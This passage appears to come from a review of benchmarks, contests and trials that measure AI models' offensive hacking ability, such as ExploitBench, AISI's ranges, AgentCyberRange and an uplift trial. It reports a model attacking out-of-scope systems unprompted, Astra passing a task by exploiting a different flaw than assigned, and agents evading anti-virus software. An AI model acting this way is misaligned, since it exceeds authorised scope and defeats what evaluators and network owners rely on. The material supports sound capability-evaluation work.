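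OpenAI later used an updated version with 869 tasks, replaced the time limit with a token limit and kept the test environment offline. Isolation matters because agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems in 2026. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. These scores suggest rapid progress on a test that is still far from saturated, although they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

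### ExploitBench

A pass-or-fail test can't show how far a failed attempt got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 steps in five groups. The test keeps V8's normal defences on but runs the engine without the rest of the browser. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each run. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

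The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model completed at least one step in each group.

| Group of steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gaining some control inside the engine's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gaining access to memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
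| Redirecting the program or running chosen code | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is weak evidence of skill, because the model receives the fix and can see which lines it changed. The large differences are in how often the models crossed the boundary of the protected memory. Mythos Preview did so on about half the flaws, while the public models almost never did. Mythos Preview also used all 18 flaws in the last row to run its own code. GPT-5.5 redirected the program in one case but ran its own code only when the researchers put it in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

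This was in May 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI's method gives a flaw full credit if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise credits the fraction of the 16 steps it completed. The total is the average over the 41 flaws:

score = (1/41) Σ *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 for a complete exploit and otherwise the number of completed steps divided by 16. A score of 100% is only possible with a complete exploit in every one of the 41 tasks.

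Partial credit makes lower scores harder to interpret. A model would score about 78% if it completed 30 exploits and three steps on each of the other 11 flaws, or if it completed 20 exploits and nine steps on each of the other 21. Sol's 78.5% could fit either pattern.

### How much of the perfect score was recall?

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's result. In one task it cites as an example, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw catalogued in 2023 but failed to exploit it. Astra then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run its own code.

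Astra still had to build a working exploit in this case, so it did more than repeat an answer. But it didn't show that it could exploit the flaw it had been given, which is what the task was meant to measure. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the solution, but ExploitBench's automatic grader checks what the exploit achieves and doesn't separately check which flaw it used.

The grader protects against straightforward copying by changing details of the target between rounds, so an exploit with fixed memory addresses from a published example fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses in their main runs, and none earned credit. They saw models recalling general techniques, much as a human specialist would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that Lee and another specialist had privately dismissed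 as too complex to work reliably, which is hard to explain as recall of a published solution.

To test Astra on less familiar material, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, along with those of several other tests without production safeguards:

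| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering of private programs, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |

OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% result to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. The higher figure is a better estimate of what Sol can do.

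Astra may have relied on recall, which would explain its fall from 100% to 39%, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

One is that the new tasks are harder. They require exploits that work in official Chrome releases as well as in the engine, and some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. If only 12 did, to take a hypothetical number, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra would have achieved about two-thirds of it.

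The scoring also seems to differ. OpenAI's three published figures are probably average success rates over repeated attempts, because a count of how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited at least once would give a multiple of 5%, and none of the figures is one. The older test counts the best of five attempts. If so, Astra's 39% could correspond to anything from 39% to about 92% under the older rule. The score would remain 39% if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, and it would rise to about 92% if Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw (1 − 0.61^5 ≈ 0.92).

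The easiest way to help distinguish between the explanations is to score both sets by the same rule, with the same limits. Human specialists could also try to exploit the 20 new flaws to find out how many are exploitable and how hard they are to exploit compared with the older ones.

A stronger test would compare models with different training cutoffs on matched vulnerabilities from before and after those cutoffs. Each model's score should drop at its own cutoff if recall matters, whereas all models should do worse on the same vulnerabilities if the newer ones are harder.

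Testers can also look at how the model reached each solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that existing contamination detectors rely on statistics for a whole benchmark and can't be used to judge a single solution, whereas a record of the model's actions can. Reviewing these records for ExploitBench would show how many of Astra's 41 exploits used the intended flaw. It would be less good at detecting when the model applied a remembered technique to the intended flaw.

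Some of Astra's ability clearly doesn't depend on recalling public flaws. It found and used two zero-days while working on the new set, and it did far better than Sol on SRE-Bench, whose programs were written privately for the test. However, SRE-Bench measures how well a model understands programs, not how well it exploits them. Astra's score on the new V8 flaws is more than three times Sol's better score. Twenty flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but the evidence for a real improvement is good. The evidence on how much recall contributed to the perfect score is much weaker.

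### What saturated tests are still good for

A saturated test can still help rule out dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails basic tasks after serious elicitation is unlikely to manage a difficult intrusion alone. Developers can therefore use such tasks as a quick first check before running slower tests. OpenAI, for example, treated strong results on its 2025 tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

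Older tests are also still useful for comparing weaker models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models for security work, uses CyberGym, Cybench and other capture-the-flag sets for its numerical comparisons. It uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym only to find the limits of what its models can do. Tests that no longer distinguish Astra from its closest rivals can therefore still track how quickly smaller models catch up.

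Changing the measure can also recover some information. Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts but 88.0% in one, so allowing only one attempt leaves more room to see improvement. Testers can also compare how many tokens models use. At four attempts, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens on SRE-Bench as Sol.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends an older test. It uses 920 tasks built from past vulnerabilities, but the model has to find the flaw in the code, produce an input that triggers it and write a fix. Tests from the software's own developers then help check that the fix has not broken anything else.

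## Comparisons with human experts

Comparing a model with people makes its score easier to interpret, because 90% on a set of puzzles means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the puzzles are. Testers have entered models in hacking competitions, converted their success rates into hours of expert work, and run agents on a network alongside professionals. They have also compared people working with and without a model.

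### Competitions

Most hacking competitions give teams a day or more to solve capture-the-flag tasks. The tasks are usually new, which avoids contamination, and the organisers publish how every human team did.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in the first half of 2025. Two were about defending a network. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives these results for the other five:

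| Competition | Entrants | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | Mainly school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | AI agents and human enthusiasts | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | Expert teams | None | |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams | None | |
| Airbnb | Technology companies' teams | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

At Airbnb's event, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days. It was fast at tasks within its ability, partly because several copies worked on different tasks at once, but extra time hardly helped with the rest. Someone judging Claude by its rank after the first hour would have greatly overestimated its ability.

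Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the human teams, so the result shows that Claude was well below the best teams but not how far below. Rank can also depend on accidents. At the Hack The Box event, the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time.

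OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better against strong opposition later that year. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in three events, including the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest competitions. GPT-5 came 25th in that round, ahead of 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one task. The team ranked third in the world came 24th and the team ranked seventh came 26th. That doesn't make GPT-5 the equal of either, since 23 other teams finished above both, and a leading team can have a bad weekend or send only a few of its members.

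The researchers pasted tasks into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's Codex scaffold. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected itself. The model therefore competed with modest human help.

Speed comparisons also need care. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography task that only 32 human teams solved. Those teams took a median of 5 hours 52 minutes, and the fastest took 25 minutes. The clock for human teams started when the organisers published the task, so it also counted any time they spent sleeping or working on other tasks.

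In October 2025, the security company Dragos held a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and factories. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report on an agent that their company, Alias Robotics, entered against more than 1,000 teams. The agent used the company's own security model and occasionally other models. It held first place between the seventh and eighth hours and solved 32 of the 34 tasks. Its makers stopped it halfway through the contest, and it finished sixth. The top three teams each solved 33 tasks.

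Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that the agent reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams, but the fastest human team was only ten minutes behind it. People fetched the tasks, submitted the answers and gave the agent some guidance, and the agent used every official hint available. Much of the contest involved analysing logs, recorded network traffic and malicious programs, which is closer to investigating an attack on a factory than to carrying one out.

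A month later, the training company Hack The Box set the same 36 tasks for human-only teams and teams with AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best teams with AI were three to four times as fast as their human-only rivals, but the only team to solve all 36 tasks was human-only, and the best team with AI solved 32. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern, in which AI gave the largest advantage on medium tasks and senior practitioners stayed ahead on the hardest.

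Purely human teams to compare with AI became harder to find during 2026. In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent. Half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, and 15 teams completed every task, up from two. AI probably contributed, but the tasks and teams had also changed, and Hack The Box can't separate the causes.

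The finals of Codegate, a major hacking contest in Seoul, admitted an autonomous AI entrant for the first time in July 2026. The journalist 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that it came 18th in the general division, and that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. The AI was therefore competing against people who also used AI, so its rank understates how it would have done against unaided people.

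Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that, as of April, agents could finish the easier contests, where the team that spent the most on fast agents often won, but that they could not solve most tasks alone at the hardest events, such as DEF CON. Both findings predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

### Cyber time horizons

A model's rank in a competition depends on who else entered. A time horizon is meant to avoid this by measuring the model against the time that experts need for each task. To calculate one, testers record how long experts take on a set of tasks or ask them to estimate it. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the expert time increases. The horizon is the expert time at which the curve drops to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

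One common curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t* as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes if *b* is 1 and 30 minutes if *b* is 2. Testers therefore need enough tasks of different lengths to measure the slope, and a horizon is meaningless without its success rate.

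Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, argues that the main advantage of task horizons is that policymakers can understand them. His example is a model that can do a 6-minute offensive task half the time, with that task length doubling every five months.

AISI calculates time horizons from its suite of narrow tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and relies on estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

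In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

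The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks tested by METR, a research nonprofit. The overall direction is therefore well supported, but the horizons of the newest models are much less certain.

AISI did not have enough long tasks. Its longest takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on all six every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Fitting the curve requires failures, and these models hardly failed. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model able to do only 61% of all eight-hour tasks would have about a 5% chance of being able to do six picked at random (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The lengths of the six tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has human timings for only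 a few of them.

AISI keeps the token limit low so that old and new models face the same conditions, and because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit probably makes progress look slower than it was.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, suggests how much the token limit matters. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found that models' 50% time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the study's rate.

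A three-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, and the model may take ten minutes or ten hours. Even when measured well, expert time is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model, because models find some tasks hard that experts finish quickly and some easy that take experts a long time. The tasks behind these figures are also self-contained, so a model that reliably solves eight-hour puzzles may not be able to complete an eight-hour intrusion.

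### Agents and professionals on a live network

Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report the flaws they find. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten of them to test a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same job to AI agents, including ARTEMIS, a scaffold the Stanford-led team built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others working in parallel, and a separate component checks findings before submission.

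Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The researchers scored each valid finding on its severity and on the technical skill needed to find and exploit it. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
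| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Any scoring scheme for this kind of work is partly arbitrary, but this result doesn't depend much on the scheme. The same version came second when ranked by severity alone, and third when ranked by complexity or by the number of valid findings.

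ARTEMIS's cost advantage over professionals is less clear than the study's summary suggests. The summary compares $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

The GPT-5 results are good evidence that elicitation matters a lot in long tasks. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, a gap Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS but only 19.4 with CyAgent, so a tester who used only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse than every professional.

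ARTEMIS made more false reports than the human professionals did. The better version got two of its 11 submissions wrong and the GPT-5 version got five wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a page loading for a successful login. It also struggled with graphical interfaces and so missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But both versions exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its control page.

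Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had mostly failed to notice the flaws rather than lacked the skill to exploit them, though a hint also helps an agent judge when to keep looking.

The sample is too small for statistical tests, and the top professional had an advantage from studying the network's public side before the test began. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks. The professionals kept submitting findings throughout the test, so a longer one might have favoured them.

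The test differed most from a real attack in that the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Neither the people nor the agents had to avoid detection. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), the RAND Corporation's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues call for tests in which active defenders try to detect and stop the attack. They accept that such tests cost much more and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

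### People with and without a model

Comparing agents with people doesn't show what they can do together. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants in a live contest to examine how they used and trusted an AI assistant. It also ran four autonomous agents on the same new tasks.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured uplift in a controlled trial of 40 people. The researchers matched participants in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair access to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, in which an outer zone faced the internet and the other zones were reachable only from inside. Experts checked every finding against recordings and scored it by severity.

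| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested forbidden systems | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is strong evidence of uplift in this setting. The median score rose more than fourfold, but the highest score came from someone working without a model. As in the competitions, AI helped mid-level participants much more than top ones.

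The model helped people reach internal machines mostly by helping them get inside. People who got inside had findings on about eight machines on average, whether or not they had a model. The model may still have helped after entry, since it probably helped some less skilled people get in, and they would otherwise have done worse once inside.

People using the model also tended to attack in the same way. Of the 13 who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Two people without a model got in through a gateway that nobody with the model managed to exploit. Defenders who know which routes users of a popular model tend to take could close those first, although users of a different model might take others.

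The model made people less careful about staying within the permitted scope. Those using it took 505 actions against out-of-scope systems, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions, but the problem was widespread even without them. In some cases the model went out of scope without being told to, and in others a person approved its suggestion. Going out of scope could get a penetration tester into legal trouble. A criminal wouldn't care about the scope, but careless activity could lead to detection.

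Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once with no human help. It produced 22 valid findings and scored 76, more than the average person using it, but found nothing on the internal machines. They take this as a sign that people and models together can get further than either alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because 7 of the 20 people using the model also failed to get inside. Even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside, it would fail 35% of the time. A fair comparison would have needed 20 runs of the agent.

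The size of the uplift may differ for other models or networks. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom refused permitted security work, and a stronger one might have helped more. The participants also had some experience, so the trial can't show whether a model would let a complete beginner break in, the change many company thresholds are meant to detect.

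## Simulated attacks with many stages

In the uplift trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone found 22 flaws on the outer part of a simulated network but none on the machines behind it. Those findings would be useful in a security audit, but an intruder who wanted a file from an internal server would have failed. Multi-stage tests measure whether a model can get past obstacles on several machines to reach one final objective, such as control of a whole company network.

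The stages depend on each other. A server that the model can't reach from outside may become reachable once it controls a neighbouring machine, and a password stored in one place may open an account in another. In a capture-the-flag task, the model usually knows that the program in front of it has a flaw, but in a multi-stage test it has to work out which machines are worth attacking, keep track of what it has collected and change course when an approach fails.

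### Google's 13 end-to-end challenges

Google expected its key skills challenges to become too easy for models, so it developed a harder set with the same outside company. The 13 new challenges simulate complete attacks and cover all seven attack chains from the 2025 cost framework. In a typical sequence, the model has to do reconnaissance, exploit one vulnerability, map the internal network and then exploit a second vulnerability.

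Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in November 2025, although one success in 75 attempts at a challenge would have counted as solving it. This is weak evidence of how close the model came, because a model that completes every stage except the last scores zero, the same as one that gets stuck on reconnaissance. Google called the result preliminary and did not report how many stages the model completed, so readers could not tell from the result how much a later model would have to improve before it began to succeed.

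### PACEbench and the second machine

PACEbench offers some evidence on where models of that period got stuck. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* to test Gemini 3 Pro and nine other models. The February 2026 version has 32 environments in four groups:

- 17 with a single machine that has a documented vulnerability
- 7 with several machines the model can reach directly, often including some with no useful flaw
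- 5 in which the model must break into one machine to reach the next
- 3 in which a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests, protects the vulnerable application

The models had five attempts at each task. The table shows the scores of three well-known models on a scale from 0 to 1. The total gives more weight to the two groups with several machines.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
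|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Several machines | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Chained machines | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Behind a firewall | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.161 |

Adding machines with nothing to exploit was enough to lower the scores. Models that could exploit a vulnerability in isolation often failed to find it among several machines, or got stuck investigating the added ones.

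The hardest chain had three documented vulnerabilities across two connected networks, and no model completed it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through the first stages, such as breaking into the first machine, but stalled when they had to move to the next one. They didn't properly use information from the first machine, or they lost track of the overall goal. If Google's challenges are similar, Gemini 3 Pro probably failed them partway through rather than at the start.

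Some of the PACEbench scores should be read with caution. Tasks are supposed to be scored pass or fail, so an average over five tasks should be a multiple of 0.2. The scores for chained machines don't all fit this rule, so they probably include credit for partial progress. According to the paper's text, no model got past a firewall, but the table of scores gives three models a third of the marks for firewalls. Without those marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's total would fall to about 0.27, which would still be the highest. Because the text and table conflict, the results don't show whether these models could get past a firewall.

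### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its two original ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, to show partial progress as well as success. Experts design each range as a network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that an attacker works through in sequence. The attack begins after the intruder has gained access to the network.

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Its 32 steps fall under nine milestones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It would take a human an estimated 20 hours, considerably longer than any of AISI's narrow tasks.

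Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it took models longer to solve. Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of ranges, since a designer can count a day's work as one step or ten.

Counting steps is more useful for following progress within one range. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped advancing early in The Last Ones. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for both. Models then began to finish the range:

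| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Full completions of The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch, except for the average, which comes from The Decoder. In a later post, AISI reported three completions in ten runs instead of two, without explaining the change. The difference hardly matters, because ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

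The averages can also mislead, because a few finished runs raise them considerably. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs, which contributed 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its seven unfinished runs must therefore have averaged 17 or 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. The same calculation gives an average of 19 or 20 for GPT-5.5's eight unfinished runs. Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at getting most of the way through the attack, and neither model was close to finishing reliably.

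The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower. The AI Security Institute reports that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the test gave little information about how it would have handled the industrial equipment.

The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different points in its development. Epoch AI explains that the early version was an internal checkpoint with cyber abilities very close to GPT-5.5's. Anthropic released the much stronger "April" version to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for cyber defence. Some people who called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early version, which contributed to the dispute over whether the model's abilities were exaggerated.

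The results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better. It completed the range in six of ten runs, and the older one did so in three of ten. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, provides stronger evidence. AISI concludes that a later iteration of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what frontier models can do. A result therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, and a developer that keeps training a model after the test may release something more capable under the same name.

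### CyScenarioBench

A model might complete two ranges from one institute because of something particular to those ranges. CyScenarioBench is a useful check because a different organisation, Irregular, designed it. Its ten long scenarios test whether a model can plan an operation, adapt as it goes and recover when an intermediate step fails.

Irregular introduced the benchmark in December 2025. According to Irregular's *Publications* page, GPT-5.2-Codex performed strongly that month on well-defined technical tasks, particularly finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but showed limitations in scenarios with many stages. Google had found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro a month earlier.

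GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on Irregular's narrow network and vulnerability tasks but still averaged only 27% on CyScenarioBench. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

Astra's 59% average includes a zero for the scenario it never solved. It must have averaged about 66% across the other nine scenarios, so it failed roughly one attempt in three on those.

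The rise from 27% to 59% is strong evidence of progress, since both results come from the same test. However, Irregular has published little about the individual scenarios, so it is hard to say what kind of real operation a 59% success rate corresponds to.

### Losing the way inside a network

Open test suites make it easier to see why attacks fail, because their designers publish the networks and analyse the attempts. AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University suite, has eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 are on a route to the goal and the other 113 are decoys.

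The suite measures progress by checking for a marker that the agent has to leave on each machine it takes over. GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% therefore reflects how much of the networks it captured, not the share of ranges it took over completely. The best agents captured nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others.

Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts of up to two hours and 500 steps. GPT-5.5's score rises to 43.9% if a machine counts as captured when any of the three attempts succeeded, so different attempts captured different machines. In one attempt, for example, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with an existing attack tool, but in another it got in by writing its own exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with an average of 15.0%, although this excludes 12 runs that it refused to continue for safety reasons.

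Liu and colleagues examined the failures and found that agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness. An experienced penetration tester would choose targets by what they expose and what they might lead to, but the agents were poor at this.

Agents also overlooked information they had gained access to. In one range, the planned attack route went through a company wiki that contained passwords for the code repository. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never reached the repository or the vulnerable application whose code was stored there. Liu and colleagues then took the tasks that every other agent had failed and ran PentestGPT-V2 on them. This agent adds specialised penetration-testing software around the model, but it failed in the same way.

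AgentCyberRange has only eight ranges, so a few unusual designs could affect the results. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build ranges in bulk. AI agents first attack 239 packaged vulnerabilities one at a time and record what access each attack needs and provides. The system then looks for combinations in which one attack provides the access another needs. For instance, a flaw that only lets an attacker read files can't lead to an attack that requires running commands. Finally, an agent with full instructions tries each combined attack, and the system keeps only the ranges where the attack works.

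The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, has 287 attack chains, each in networks of four sizes, making 1,148 ranges. Every chain requires the model to take over three machines in order. Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | First machine, full information | All three machines, full information | All three machines, address and goal only |
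|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

With full information, the model knew which documented vulnerability each target had and received any passwords it needed. Even then, between a quarter and almost half of the attempts that captured the first machine failed to capture all three.

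The information given to the model made an even larger difference. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 15.4% when it had only the entry address and the goal. Adding a map of the network raised the rate to only 20.1%, which suggests that knowing where the machines were helped much less than knowing how they were vulnerable. Some of the effect may arise because naming a public vulnerability can help a model recall details from its training data.

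In a larger set of attempts, the lack of information also hurt Kimi-K3 after its first success. When the model had only the address and goal, it captured at least one machine in 46.3% of attempts and all three in 15.1%. So about a third of the attempts that captured at least one machine went on to capture all three, compared with about three-quarters when the model had full information. This fits the failures in AgentCyberRange, where agents could often exploit a weakness but had trouble working out where to go next.

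Network size mattered less. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate with full information fell from 60.8% to 50.2%. Its median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, so some attempts in large networks may have failed only because they ran out of time.

RangeBench probably favours attacks that AI agents can already carry out, since it keeps a range only if an agent given instructions can complete it. Jiang and colleagues checked this by having Kimi-K3 attempt 150 rejected ranges, and it completed 12. The bias therefore seems modest, although Kimi-K3 may share some of the first agent's weaknesses. A more important limitation is that the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6-Luna's low score may also reflect something other than ability, because the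 model used far fewer steps than the others and refusals counted as failures.

### What the simulations leave out

Neither of AISI's original ranges has active defenders or security software that could stop an attack. Models also aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so they can scan every machine and try one approach after another. AISI therefore concluded from the first completions of The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

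Four of AgentCyberRange's eight ranges require agents to evade defences, and some ranges contain honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract and expose intruders. In selected ranges, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. Some machines also restart occasionally, so an intruder needs a way to regain access.

When anti-virus software removed their malicious code, the attacking agents could often adapt and recover their access. But they repeatedly triggered the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which in a real attack could have revealed their route to the defenders. A test that records only which machines an agent captured would miss this weakness. Testers could report both the overall success rate and the share of attacks that reach the goal before the first serious alert. Comparing the two would show how much of a model's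 success depends on nobody monitoring the network.

Simulated networks also largely lack ordinary users. AgentCyberRange, for example, doesn't test phishing or other ways of deceiving people. Their absence could make a simulation harder or easier than a real attack. Employees reuse passwords and open malicious attachments, which gives intruders opportunities that a simulated network may not offer. But employees also notice when their computers behave strangely, and fill a network with documents and messages that an intruder has to search. A model that fails to search one simulated wiki properly might do worse with the files of a thousand employees.

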